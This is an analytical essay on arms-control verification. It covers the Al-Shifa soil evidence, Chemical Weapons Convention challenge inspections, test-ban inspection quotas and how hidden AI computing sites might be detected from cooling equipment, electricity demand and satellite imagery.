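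A harder question is whether EMPTA would have lasted in the soil long enough to be detected. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the laboratory had apparently analysed the soil a month after collection. When a laboratory hired by the plant's owner added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it recovered less than 2 per cent after five days. At that pace, even pure EMPTA would fall below 0.1 parts per billion within 30 days. Breakdown may slow as the chemical binds to soil grains, and a dry or frozen sample would keep it longer, so the experiment does not refute the CIA's result. But the result depends on how the CIA stored the soil, which it never explained.

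EMPTA breaks down into EMPA, which should last for years. British chemists had found sarin's corresponding breakdown product in a Kurdish village four years after an attack. The European laboratories that tested samples from the ruins for the plant's owner, Salah Idris, found neither EMPTA nor EMPA. If an EMPTA spill would leave detectable EMPA 80 per cent of the time, that negative result cuts the odds that the plant had spilled EMPTA to a fifth of their previous value. However, Idris had an interest in the outcome, and the samples probably did not come from the spot where the operative had dug.

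Al-Shifa made medicines and sold them in Khartoum. In a letter to President Clinton, Human Rights Watch (1998) wrote that US officials admitted they had not known this, and had relied partly on a company website that mentioned no products. The former officials said that the CIA did know but never told the cabinet. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that a plant that makes medicines could also make something else. It also pointed out that the soil could at most show that EMPTA had once been there, perhaps in storage.

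The case for the strike therefore depended on four claims: the soil contained EMPTA, the EMPTA came from the plant, the plant was still involved in August, and bin Laden had access to the product. Better laboratory work would have strengthened only the first. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 41 per cent.

The probability that Al-Shifa was producing VX was also low before the test. Earlier reports about Sudan had concerned mustard gas rather than VX, and Al-Shifa was not among the suspected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998). Some of the apparent corroboration was probably one source counted twice. Senior State Department officials believed they had reached an independent verdict on bin Laden's access to VX, but the 9/11 Commission found that they and the White House counterterrorism staff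 had probably relied on the same source. Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, warned that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options.

Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, later said he had thought about what would happen if the government spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. His argument depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If sparing a real weapons plant is M times as bad as bombing an innocent one, bombing is the better choice whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + M). With M = 9 that is only 10 per cent. A government can therefore have reason to act on evidence that would not support a finding of violation, but it should then say it is acting on a risk. American officials said at first that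 the plant was involved in producing chemical weapons, although their intelligence showed only the presence of EMPTA.

The calculation also leaves out the option of inspecting the plant before striking it. Sudan asked for a UN investigation after the strike, and the US government rejected it. Clinton and his advisers kept defending their judgement, citing the soil sample. The 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support their judgement. Investigators from Kroll, working for Idris's lawyers, found nothing to connect the plant or its owner with terrorism, according to The Independent's *Factory bombed by US was not terror plant*.

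### From alarm to access

In August 1998 Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so no inspectorate had a right to enter Al-Shifa. Sudan joined in May 1999, according to the Acronym Institute, and any other member can now request a challenge inspection there. Under Article IX, such a request can name any location in a member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours of receiving the request.

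The accused state may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, an arrangement called *managed access*. It may also wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives before letting the team inside the perimeter. Together with the notice, that makes five days, by which time almost all the EMPTA in Sudanese soil would be gone, though EMPA would remain.

Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory", and no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Sudan has since become the obvious candidate for one. The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and repeated the charge at the OPCW in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese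 Chemical Weapons Use*. Sudan denied it and complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW. By September, The National (2026) reported, several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection.

An inspection could settle what the evidence in that case shows. Towns buy chlorine to disinfect water, so finding a cylinder of it has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that he could see gas canisters adapted as munitions. Such canisters are much harder to explain innocently. An expert quoted by RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) called the signs strongly consistent with a weapons programme, but said that images alone could not verify it.

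States may hold back from demanding an inspection because doing so risks their reputation, and a team that finds nothing may appear to clear the accused. In 1997 a Sudanese minister told Human Rights Watch that anyone could come and check but would have to declare clearly at the end that nothing was there. Inspectors cannot honestly promise that, since a clean result only lowers the probability of a violation, but the accused state's diplomats would call it an acquittal. Making the case may also reveal sources, as it did with the CIA's soil collector.

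The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, blames a lack of will, arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. This would explain American restraint better than the restraint of the convention's many other members, any of which could make a request.

Remote detection loses much of its value if nobody asks for access. Suppose sensors would detect 40 per cent of violations, governments would request an inspection after 10 per cent of detections, and inspectors would confirm 70 per cent of the violations they went to check. Only 2.8 per cent of violations would end in a finding. Doubling the sensors' detection rate would raise this to 5.6 per cent, but getting governments to request inspections after half of detections would raise it to 14 per cent. A detection can still have effects without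 an inspection, because governments can impose sanctions and scientists can publish their results. Illegal CFC-11 production in China fell without a treaty inspection, though campaigners on the ground and action by the Chinese government probably helped.

### Three inspections or seven

A treaty can settle access in advance by giving each side a fixed number of visits. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a number while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They cut their demand from 20 inspections a year in 1960 to seven in February 1963, according to Time. The Soviet Union withdrew its own offer of three in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies, and offered two or three again in December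 1962.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 50 tremors a year remain unexplained, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors always recognise a test when they visit its site. If they choose sites at random, three visits have a 28 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven have a 55 per cent chance. Whether either chance is high enough depends on how much harm five small tests would do and how much a Soviet leader would fear a 28 per cent risk of exposure.

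Better seismology could have replaced some inspections. If it reduced the unexplained tremors from 50 to 20, including the same five tests, three visits would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, more than seven had before. In March 1963 the Harvard Crimson argued that advances in detection had made the insistence on seven inspections look unwarranted, although the US government held that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. President Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

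According to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the American and British ambassadors offered a compromise in April of about 30 inspections over seven years, an average of just over four a year. If the inspecting side could pool these visits, using ten in a suspicious year and none in a quiet one, a violator could not wait for an annual quota to run out.

The Soviet Union did not accept it. The treaty that both sides signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators kept the uncertainty low by banning only the tests each side could detect from outside, which meant permitting the tests that were hardest to detect.

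### Why access is hard to grant

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a general explanation for outcomes like this one. In their model one state might secretly arm and another watches it. If unilateral monitoring is good enough, the two can make a deal without inspections. The condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the deal's total value to the two states, and the cheater loses it if its arming succeeds, with probability λ per period, or if its arming fails but the other side detects the attempt, with probability τ. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which depends on the gain from new weapons, G, and the cost of trying, k. The factor δ, just under 1, discounts the future.

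With S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and δ left out, a deal needs a detection probability of at least 33 per cent per period if λ is 10 per cent, and at least 88 per cent if the state can arm twice as fast. An adequate detection probability therefore depends on how quickly the state would gain from a violation, as well as on the instrument.

Inspections can fill gaps in outside monitoring, but inspectors also see things that would help an enemy in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Access has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

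Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow its government. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But if innocent and guilty governments refuse inspection for the same reason, a refusal has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is almost no evidence either way. American intelligence agencies also assumed that Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, so they expected to find little evidence. Under that assumption, no negative result could have lowered their estimate of the probability that the programmes were still active, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

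The trade-off is more severe in some cases than in others. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases. Remote sampling of krypton or CFC-11 reveals little beyond the emissions themselves, so it is the least intrusive kind of transparency for the observed state.

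Inspection rules can also limit what a visit reveals. Managed access does this, as do the OPCW's field instruments, which carry only the reference data chosen for an inspection. Coe and Vaynman would still expect such measures to fail where the secret and the violation are in the same room.

Their model allows for missed violations but not false positives, a gap that matters after Al-Shifa. In practice, a compliant state risks punishment for something it did not do. If the chance of a false accusation is 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one in ten years is 70 per cent. A state that expects this gains less from compliance, so a verifier may need a high threshold for finding a violation, both to keep the deal attractive and to protect its own credibility.

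Other scholars doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification matters only once two states are open to a bargain. Older studies treat domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents win because the trade-off is severe, since each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible.

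Daley applies the trade-off to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs in advance. Special chips might show how much computing a run used without exposing the training method. But better analysis would help inspectors infer secrets from the same records that expose violations, which could make governments less willing to grant access. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A state that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to sign, however well the monitoring worked.

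## What a large computing site gives away

No treaty limits the computation used to train an AI model, but several research groups have drafted proposals for one. They worry that more capable models could help people make biological weapons, set off conflicts between states or escape human control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set limits, with bans starting between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

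A state that meant to break such a limit would hardly train its model in a building that inspectors visit, so a verifier would have to look for undeclared sites. The limit determines how large those sites would be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, credits an H100 with about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that most large training runs use. At that speed, sites of three sizes would reach the proposed limits in these times:

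| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 days | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 19 months |
| 1.4 million | 4 seconds | 6 minutes | 4 days |

Real training runs are slower, often by a factor of two or three, because chips spend time waiting for data. The last row shows the size that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast for the most powerful site of 2026. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the strictest limit in a day or two but would need years to exceed the loosest.

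The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but President Trump said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but no written statement included this. Neither agreement limits training runs or computing sites.

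### Ten megawatts under a small roof

Computing releases no substance comparable to krypton-85. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the amount released is large and easy to calculate, but a smelter or a cold store gives off the same kind of heat. That leaves inspectors to look for a large, steady user of electricity and the equipment that powers and cools it.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5 kW per square metre of floor, so the building has to shed about five times as much heat as clear noon sunlight would deliver to the same area, at about 1 kW per square metre.

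If the roof had to radiate all of that heat into surroundings at 20°C, it would reach about 280°C. Real roofs stay far cooler because the cooling system removes the heat. In a cooling tower, fans draw air through falling water and some of the water evaporates. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so evaporating a little over 4 litres a second would carry off the whole 10 MW. The energy leaves in water vapour that is hardly warmer than the surrounding air, and in dry weather the water in the tower can become colder than the air. Air-cooled equipment would have to move about 830 cubic metres of air a second to remove the same heat if the air warmed by 10 degrees.

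An infrared camera records only the radiated part of the heat. A surface at 37°C radiates about 65 W per square metre more than one at 27°C, which is just over 1 per cent of the 5 kW. Any estimate of a site's power from its surface temperature alone would therefore be far too low. Most work on finding computing sites uses ordinary photographs because the fans and cooling towers are easier to see than the heat they remove.

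### Construction and power supply

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation that steps down high-voltage grid power for the site. Warehouses also have large, flat roofs, but they have lorries and loading bays along their sides.

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images every few days, with 10-metre pixels that are enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Recognising generators or the parts of a substation takes images with pixels of 50 cm or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Images this detailed cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering a country the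 size of China once would cost more than $140 million, so an analyst would normally use free images to decide where to buy better ones.

A verifier has time to notice a large site while it is being built. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of capacity ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Before the roof hides the interior, a photograph can also show the foundations, from which an analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

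Substations are a less consistent trace. In the United States they are usually open concrete yards full of steel frames and transformers, but in China and the United Arab Emirates they are often inside plain buildings. A substation next to a suspected site may serve another customer.

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images track construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a data centre company, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site there, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image taken the day before showed the outline of the site and the beginnings of a road, which fitted the claim. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, showed two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it identified the project as a data centre.

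The company's next claim did not match the images. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. Very fast work could have completed both in the 18 days between, but images from late May and June show foundation work still under way, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also moved its opening date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase, which was closer to what the images showed.

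Ajman is a good test of whether images can check a schedule, but a weak test of whether they can find a hidden site, since the analyst knew the location and purpose before looking. The Federation of American Scientists itself considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site holds. It first finds candidate sites, mostly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, then uses satellite images to pinpoint them. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts looked for freshly cleared land there, found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data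 centre in an Ohio business park and came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

Next, they identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans and the floor space of each unit. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 212 MW by standard conversions, which is within 1 per cent of the model's estimate.

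The third step turns cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

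The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

This overhead covers the rest of the server and the networking, and Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74 for chips from makers other than Nvidia. With that factor, a site with 100 MW of IT power and chips that draw 1 kW each would hold about 57,000 chips. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

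The power needed for a given amount of computing depends heavily on the chips used. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for late 2028. At those ratios, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 12 MW in 2026 but only 4.4 MW in 2028. The physical trace of a given amount of computing is therefore shrinking quickly as chips improve, and a treaty with limits set in H100-equivalents would have to allow for this.

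Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner is known to have bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. That works for Google or Microsoft, but an analyst who found an anonymous building would have to consider every type of chip the state could have obtained. The estimate of power would be just as good, but the estimate of computing could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

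Where Epoch AI has another figure for comparison, its power estimates are between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. It also expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Omaha would mean about 170 to 330 MW. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

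Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes much larger errors. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error of 50 per cent. The model does not cover the standard Amazon data centre, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

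Other evidence can narrow the range. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including company statements, the cooling model and chip numbers. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW. Few of those sources would exist for a site that a government wanted to hide.

The database's coverage is also a poor guide to how many hidden sites analysts would find, because they found most of the listed sites through announcements and press reports, which a violator would avoid. By December 2026 the database held 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that this covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and has covered the United States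 more thoroughly than other countries.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' second case shows how an image can help estimate the power capacity of a site that has already been found. Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and holds about 200,000 AI chips. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. This matched a further 150 MW that the utility had announced for the site. The match is encouraging, but it was not a blind test because the announcement came out months before the image.

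Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI calculated a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW from this equipment, and the published figure was 300 MW. An inspector could tell from such a range that the site was enormous, but not whether it had exceeded a declared capacity by a third.

Counting turbines gave more decisive evidence. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to generate power on site. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. The October satellite image showed 12.

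The turbine count worked because the permit limited something anyone could count from above. Observers could compare the count directly with the limit of 15, without needing a model. A treaty that capped visible equipment, such as cooling capacity, would be easier to check from outside than one that capped FLOP, but it would also restrict sites that had nothing to do with AI.

### Heat seen from orbit

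Cooling units show how much power a site could use, but a photograph looks much the same whether the site is idle or busy. Thermal images can show the difference. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images from satellites, released one of a large bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels (SatVu, 2025). *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports SatVu as saying that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the campus were running. SatVu has an interest in the result, and the report gives no metered power figures to check it against.

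Pixel size matters a great deal. With pixels 3.5 metres wide, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels, enough to separate a hot row of chillers from a cool roof. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres wide, so the same building would fill a fifth of one. If its surfaces were on average 10 degrees warmer than the surroundings, the pixel would appear only about 2 degrees warmer, which a dark car park could match on a sunny day.

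SatVu launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. It can take images by day and night in infrared light with wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Surfaces at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly at about 10 micrometres, outside this range. Reflected sunlight adds to the signal in HotSat-2's range by day, so night images are easier to interpret. The ground is also cooler at night, which makes a site that runs around the clock stand out more.

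An undersea site could avoid most of these traces. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that station had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its water at one point on the surface. An underwater AI cluster might draw 150 to 200 MW and spread its heat among many submerged containers, so much of the heat would mix into the surrounding water before reaching the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* proposes listening for such clusters with underwater microphones and using satellites to look for the ships and coastal construction needed to install them. As on land, building the site may be easier to detect than running it.

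### Electricity demand and grid disturbances

The electricity meter, which normally belongs to the utility, provides the most direct measurement of a computing site. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but a computing site runs continuously, so its demand stays high and flat. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. A 10 MW site would therefore average 6 to 8 MW and use about 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours a year.

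Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a load of this size is visible in a utility's records but does not by itself identify an AI site, since many other large users also run around the clock. A meter reading is most useful when combined with an image, because a plain building that looks like a warehouse becomes suspicious if it uses 7 MW all night.

Meter records are also hard for a foreign verifier to obtain, because the utility would have to cooperate and a government hiding a site would probably instruct it not to. The operator could also generate its own power, which would keep the site's consumption out of the utility's records. In Memphis, however, the turbines that supplied such power exposed xAI. Gas turbines also need a fuel supply and, in the United States, an air quality permit. Diesel backup generators need a permit there too, and the application often states their number and size,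 which gives another rough estimate of a site's capacity.

Training can disturb the grid in a more specific way, because thousands of chips work in step, drawing full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results or save their progress. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that tens of thousands of chips speeding up or pausing together could shift a site's demand by tens of megawatts at once. A bitcoin mine does not produce this pattern, because its machines work independently. Unlike most traces of computing, these swings depend on what the chips are doing.

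Swings in a site's power demand are much harder to detect from a distance. When demand on a grid exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current drops slightly everywhere on the grid, so in principle anyone with a wall socket can record the disturbance. Suppose a large grid's frequency falls by 0.1 hertz when demand rises by 1,000 MW. A site whose demand swings by 5 MW would then shift it by 0.0005 hertz, while other changes in demand routinely shift it by 0.01 hertz or more. The swings would be much clearer in voltage readings from the substation that supplies the site, but collecting those requires access or a secret sensor. An operator can also smooth the swings with batteries, or keep idle chips busy with pointless calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to classify chips'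 work by their power use if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the verifier.

### Equipment deliveries

A site's equipment has to be delivered before the site can draw any power. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. They would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total, an unremarkable amount of freight for a commercial building site. The chillers, transformers and generators are bulkier, and some stay outdoors, where satellites can photograph them for as long as the site exists.

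Watching for deliveries is unreliable. A satellite that passes once a day, at a random moment in a ten-hour working day, has a 20 per cent chance of photographing a lorry that takes two hours to unload. Suppliers' records are a better source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that their suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could expose hidden sites. An order for 10 MW of cooling equipment for a 2,000 square metre warehouse would be hard to explain. These records help only if the suppliers cooperate or a government can compel them to, and a state with its own manufacturers could buy at home. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because so few companies make the chips.

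### Who uses the chips, and for what

None of these traces reveals whose model a site is training, or whether it is training one at all. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user of the Omaha site, although it has a detailed estimate of the site's power and knows that Google owns the chips. AI companies often rent computing capacity from cloud providers, and the terms for a particular building are frequently secret. If analysts cannot be sure who is using a well-documented site, they are unlikely to be able to tell from satellite data who is using an undeclared one.

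The Rockdale image shows the same difficulty, because the heavy computing it clearly shows is at a site that mines bitcoin. Even a building known to be full of AI chips may be answering users' questions rather than training a new model, and most proposals would permit that. A visible computing site therefore has a high likelihood ratio if the treaty bans undeclared sites, but a ratio close to 1 if it bans only training runs above a certain size, because a permitted site of the same capacity needs the same substation and fans. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the chips or their records, which governments resist because it could also expose commercial and military secrets. Without that access, outside observers could not tell when a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

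## How small a hidden computing site can be found

From outside, a verifier can look only for the building, and a small building is harder to tell from its neighbours than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: watching the listed sites, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They argue that an agreement would fail first at the third task. Inspectors can watch sites and track individual chips, so a stricter limit makes the first two tasks more expensive but not impossible. But below a certain size, a hidden site's fans and power demand no longer stand out from those of ordinary buildings.

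### Cooling equipment at three sizes

To estimate that size, Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that computing sites need with the equipment on American commercial buildings.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with such equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
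| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six small air-conditioning units | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so they mostly serve very large buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall towers beside a building that small is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment. Its air conditioning is similar to that of nearly half of all commercial buildings, so finding it raises the odds that a site is a hidden computing site by a factor of at most 2.3.

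Detection should become much harder between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents because the smaller site has less cooling for its size, not because its cooling equipment is more common. Central chillers are found on 3 per cent of all commercial buildings, and cooling towers on 3 per cent of the smaller ones. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so searching for either would flag well over 100,000 of them. By a common rule of thumb, an office needs about 100 W of cooling per square metre, or 0.2 MW for 2,000 square metres. A 10 MW site in a building of that size has 50 times as much. A 1 MW site has only as much cooling as an ordinary office of 10,000 square metres, so an analyst would have to judge whether the chillers fit the building.

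Better pictures help only a little. Drones and aircraft can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimetres across, but they still record only the outside and usually need the state's permission to fly there. Satellites need no permission, so they are the natural choice for a first screening.

### One classifier and four misses

The estimate that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from a single piece of open research. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies images of buildings as data centres or other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (a 0.5 MW university cluster and three others of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

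Four misses are very weak evidence about small sites. A program that could recognise half of all sites below 10 MW would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection boundary could lie anywhere in that range, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The significance of the perfect score on large sites depends just as much on how many there were, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not report. If there were ten, the program could have a true miss rate of 26 per cent and still find them all one time in 20. With 100 sites, that miss rate would be 3 per cent. They acknowledge that the result shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

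They also do not report a false alarm rate, which matters more in a search than in a test on known sites. Suppose a country has 500,000 buildings large enough to hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, and ten of them are hidden computing sites. A program that finds all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would list about 5,000 buildings, with one real target in every 500. For half the list to be real targets, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.002 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low, Clymer would have to run the program on about 150,000 buildings without hidden sites and get no false alarms.

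A list of 5,000 buildings is still useful if a second check is cheap. Analysts could buy sharper images of each building or ask a cooperative utility for electricity records, but sending inspectors to all 5,000 would be infeasible.

### Who else uses power around the clock

A hidden site's flat, continuous electricity demand distinguishes it from most offices and shops, but not from many other users. At 10 MW, legitimate users include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and the campuses of large hospitals and universities. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is several times the size of the hidden site.

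An analyst can rule out many of these buildings by looking at them. A smelter, for example, has long halls and handles huge quantities of ore and metal. Cryptocurrency mines are much harder to exclude because they are also computing sites, with the same transformers, fans and flat power demand.

The number of innocent electricity users grows quickly as the target shrinks. At 1 MW it includes supermarkets, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 0.1 MW it includes medium-sized businesses, of which the United States has millions. It also includes other data centres. A 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Even the upper estimates are probably too low, because the study lacked data on many Chinese and company-owned sites. On these estimates,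 lowering the threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would give a verifier between 8 and 90 times as many ordinary data centres to exclude.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and meter readings as independent checks. For innocent buildings the two are partly linked, because businesses that run refrigeration day and night also need large cooling equipment. Suppose 3 per cent of innocent buildings have suspicious cooling and 2 per cent have suspicious demand. If these traits were independent, 0.06 per cent would fail both checks. If half of the buildings with suspicious demand also had suspicious cooling, 1 per cent would fail both, about 17 times as many.

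Other sensors work only at close range, where they can pick up the vibration of compressors, the noise of fans or the electromagnetic emissions of computers, even at an underground site hidden from cameras. They are useful for confirming a suspicion about a particular site, but not for searching a country. Intercepted communications are unlikely to help much either, because chips training a model exchange their results over the site's internal network.

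### Known data centres as reference samples

To recognise an unknown site, an analyst needs examples of known ones. The largest public collection is Epoch AI's database, whose sites averaged 157 MW of IT power in late November 2026. The largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW, and the smallest are below 50 MW.

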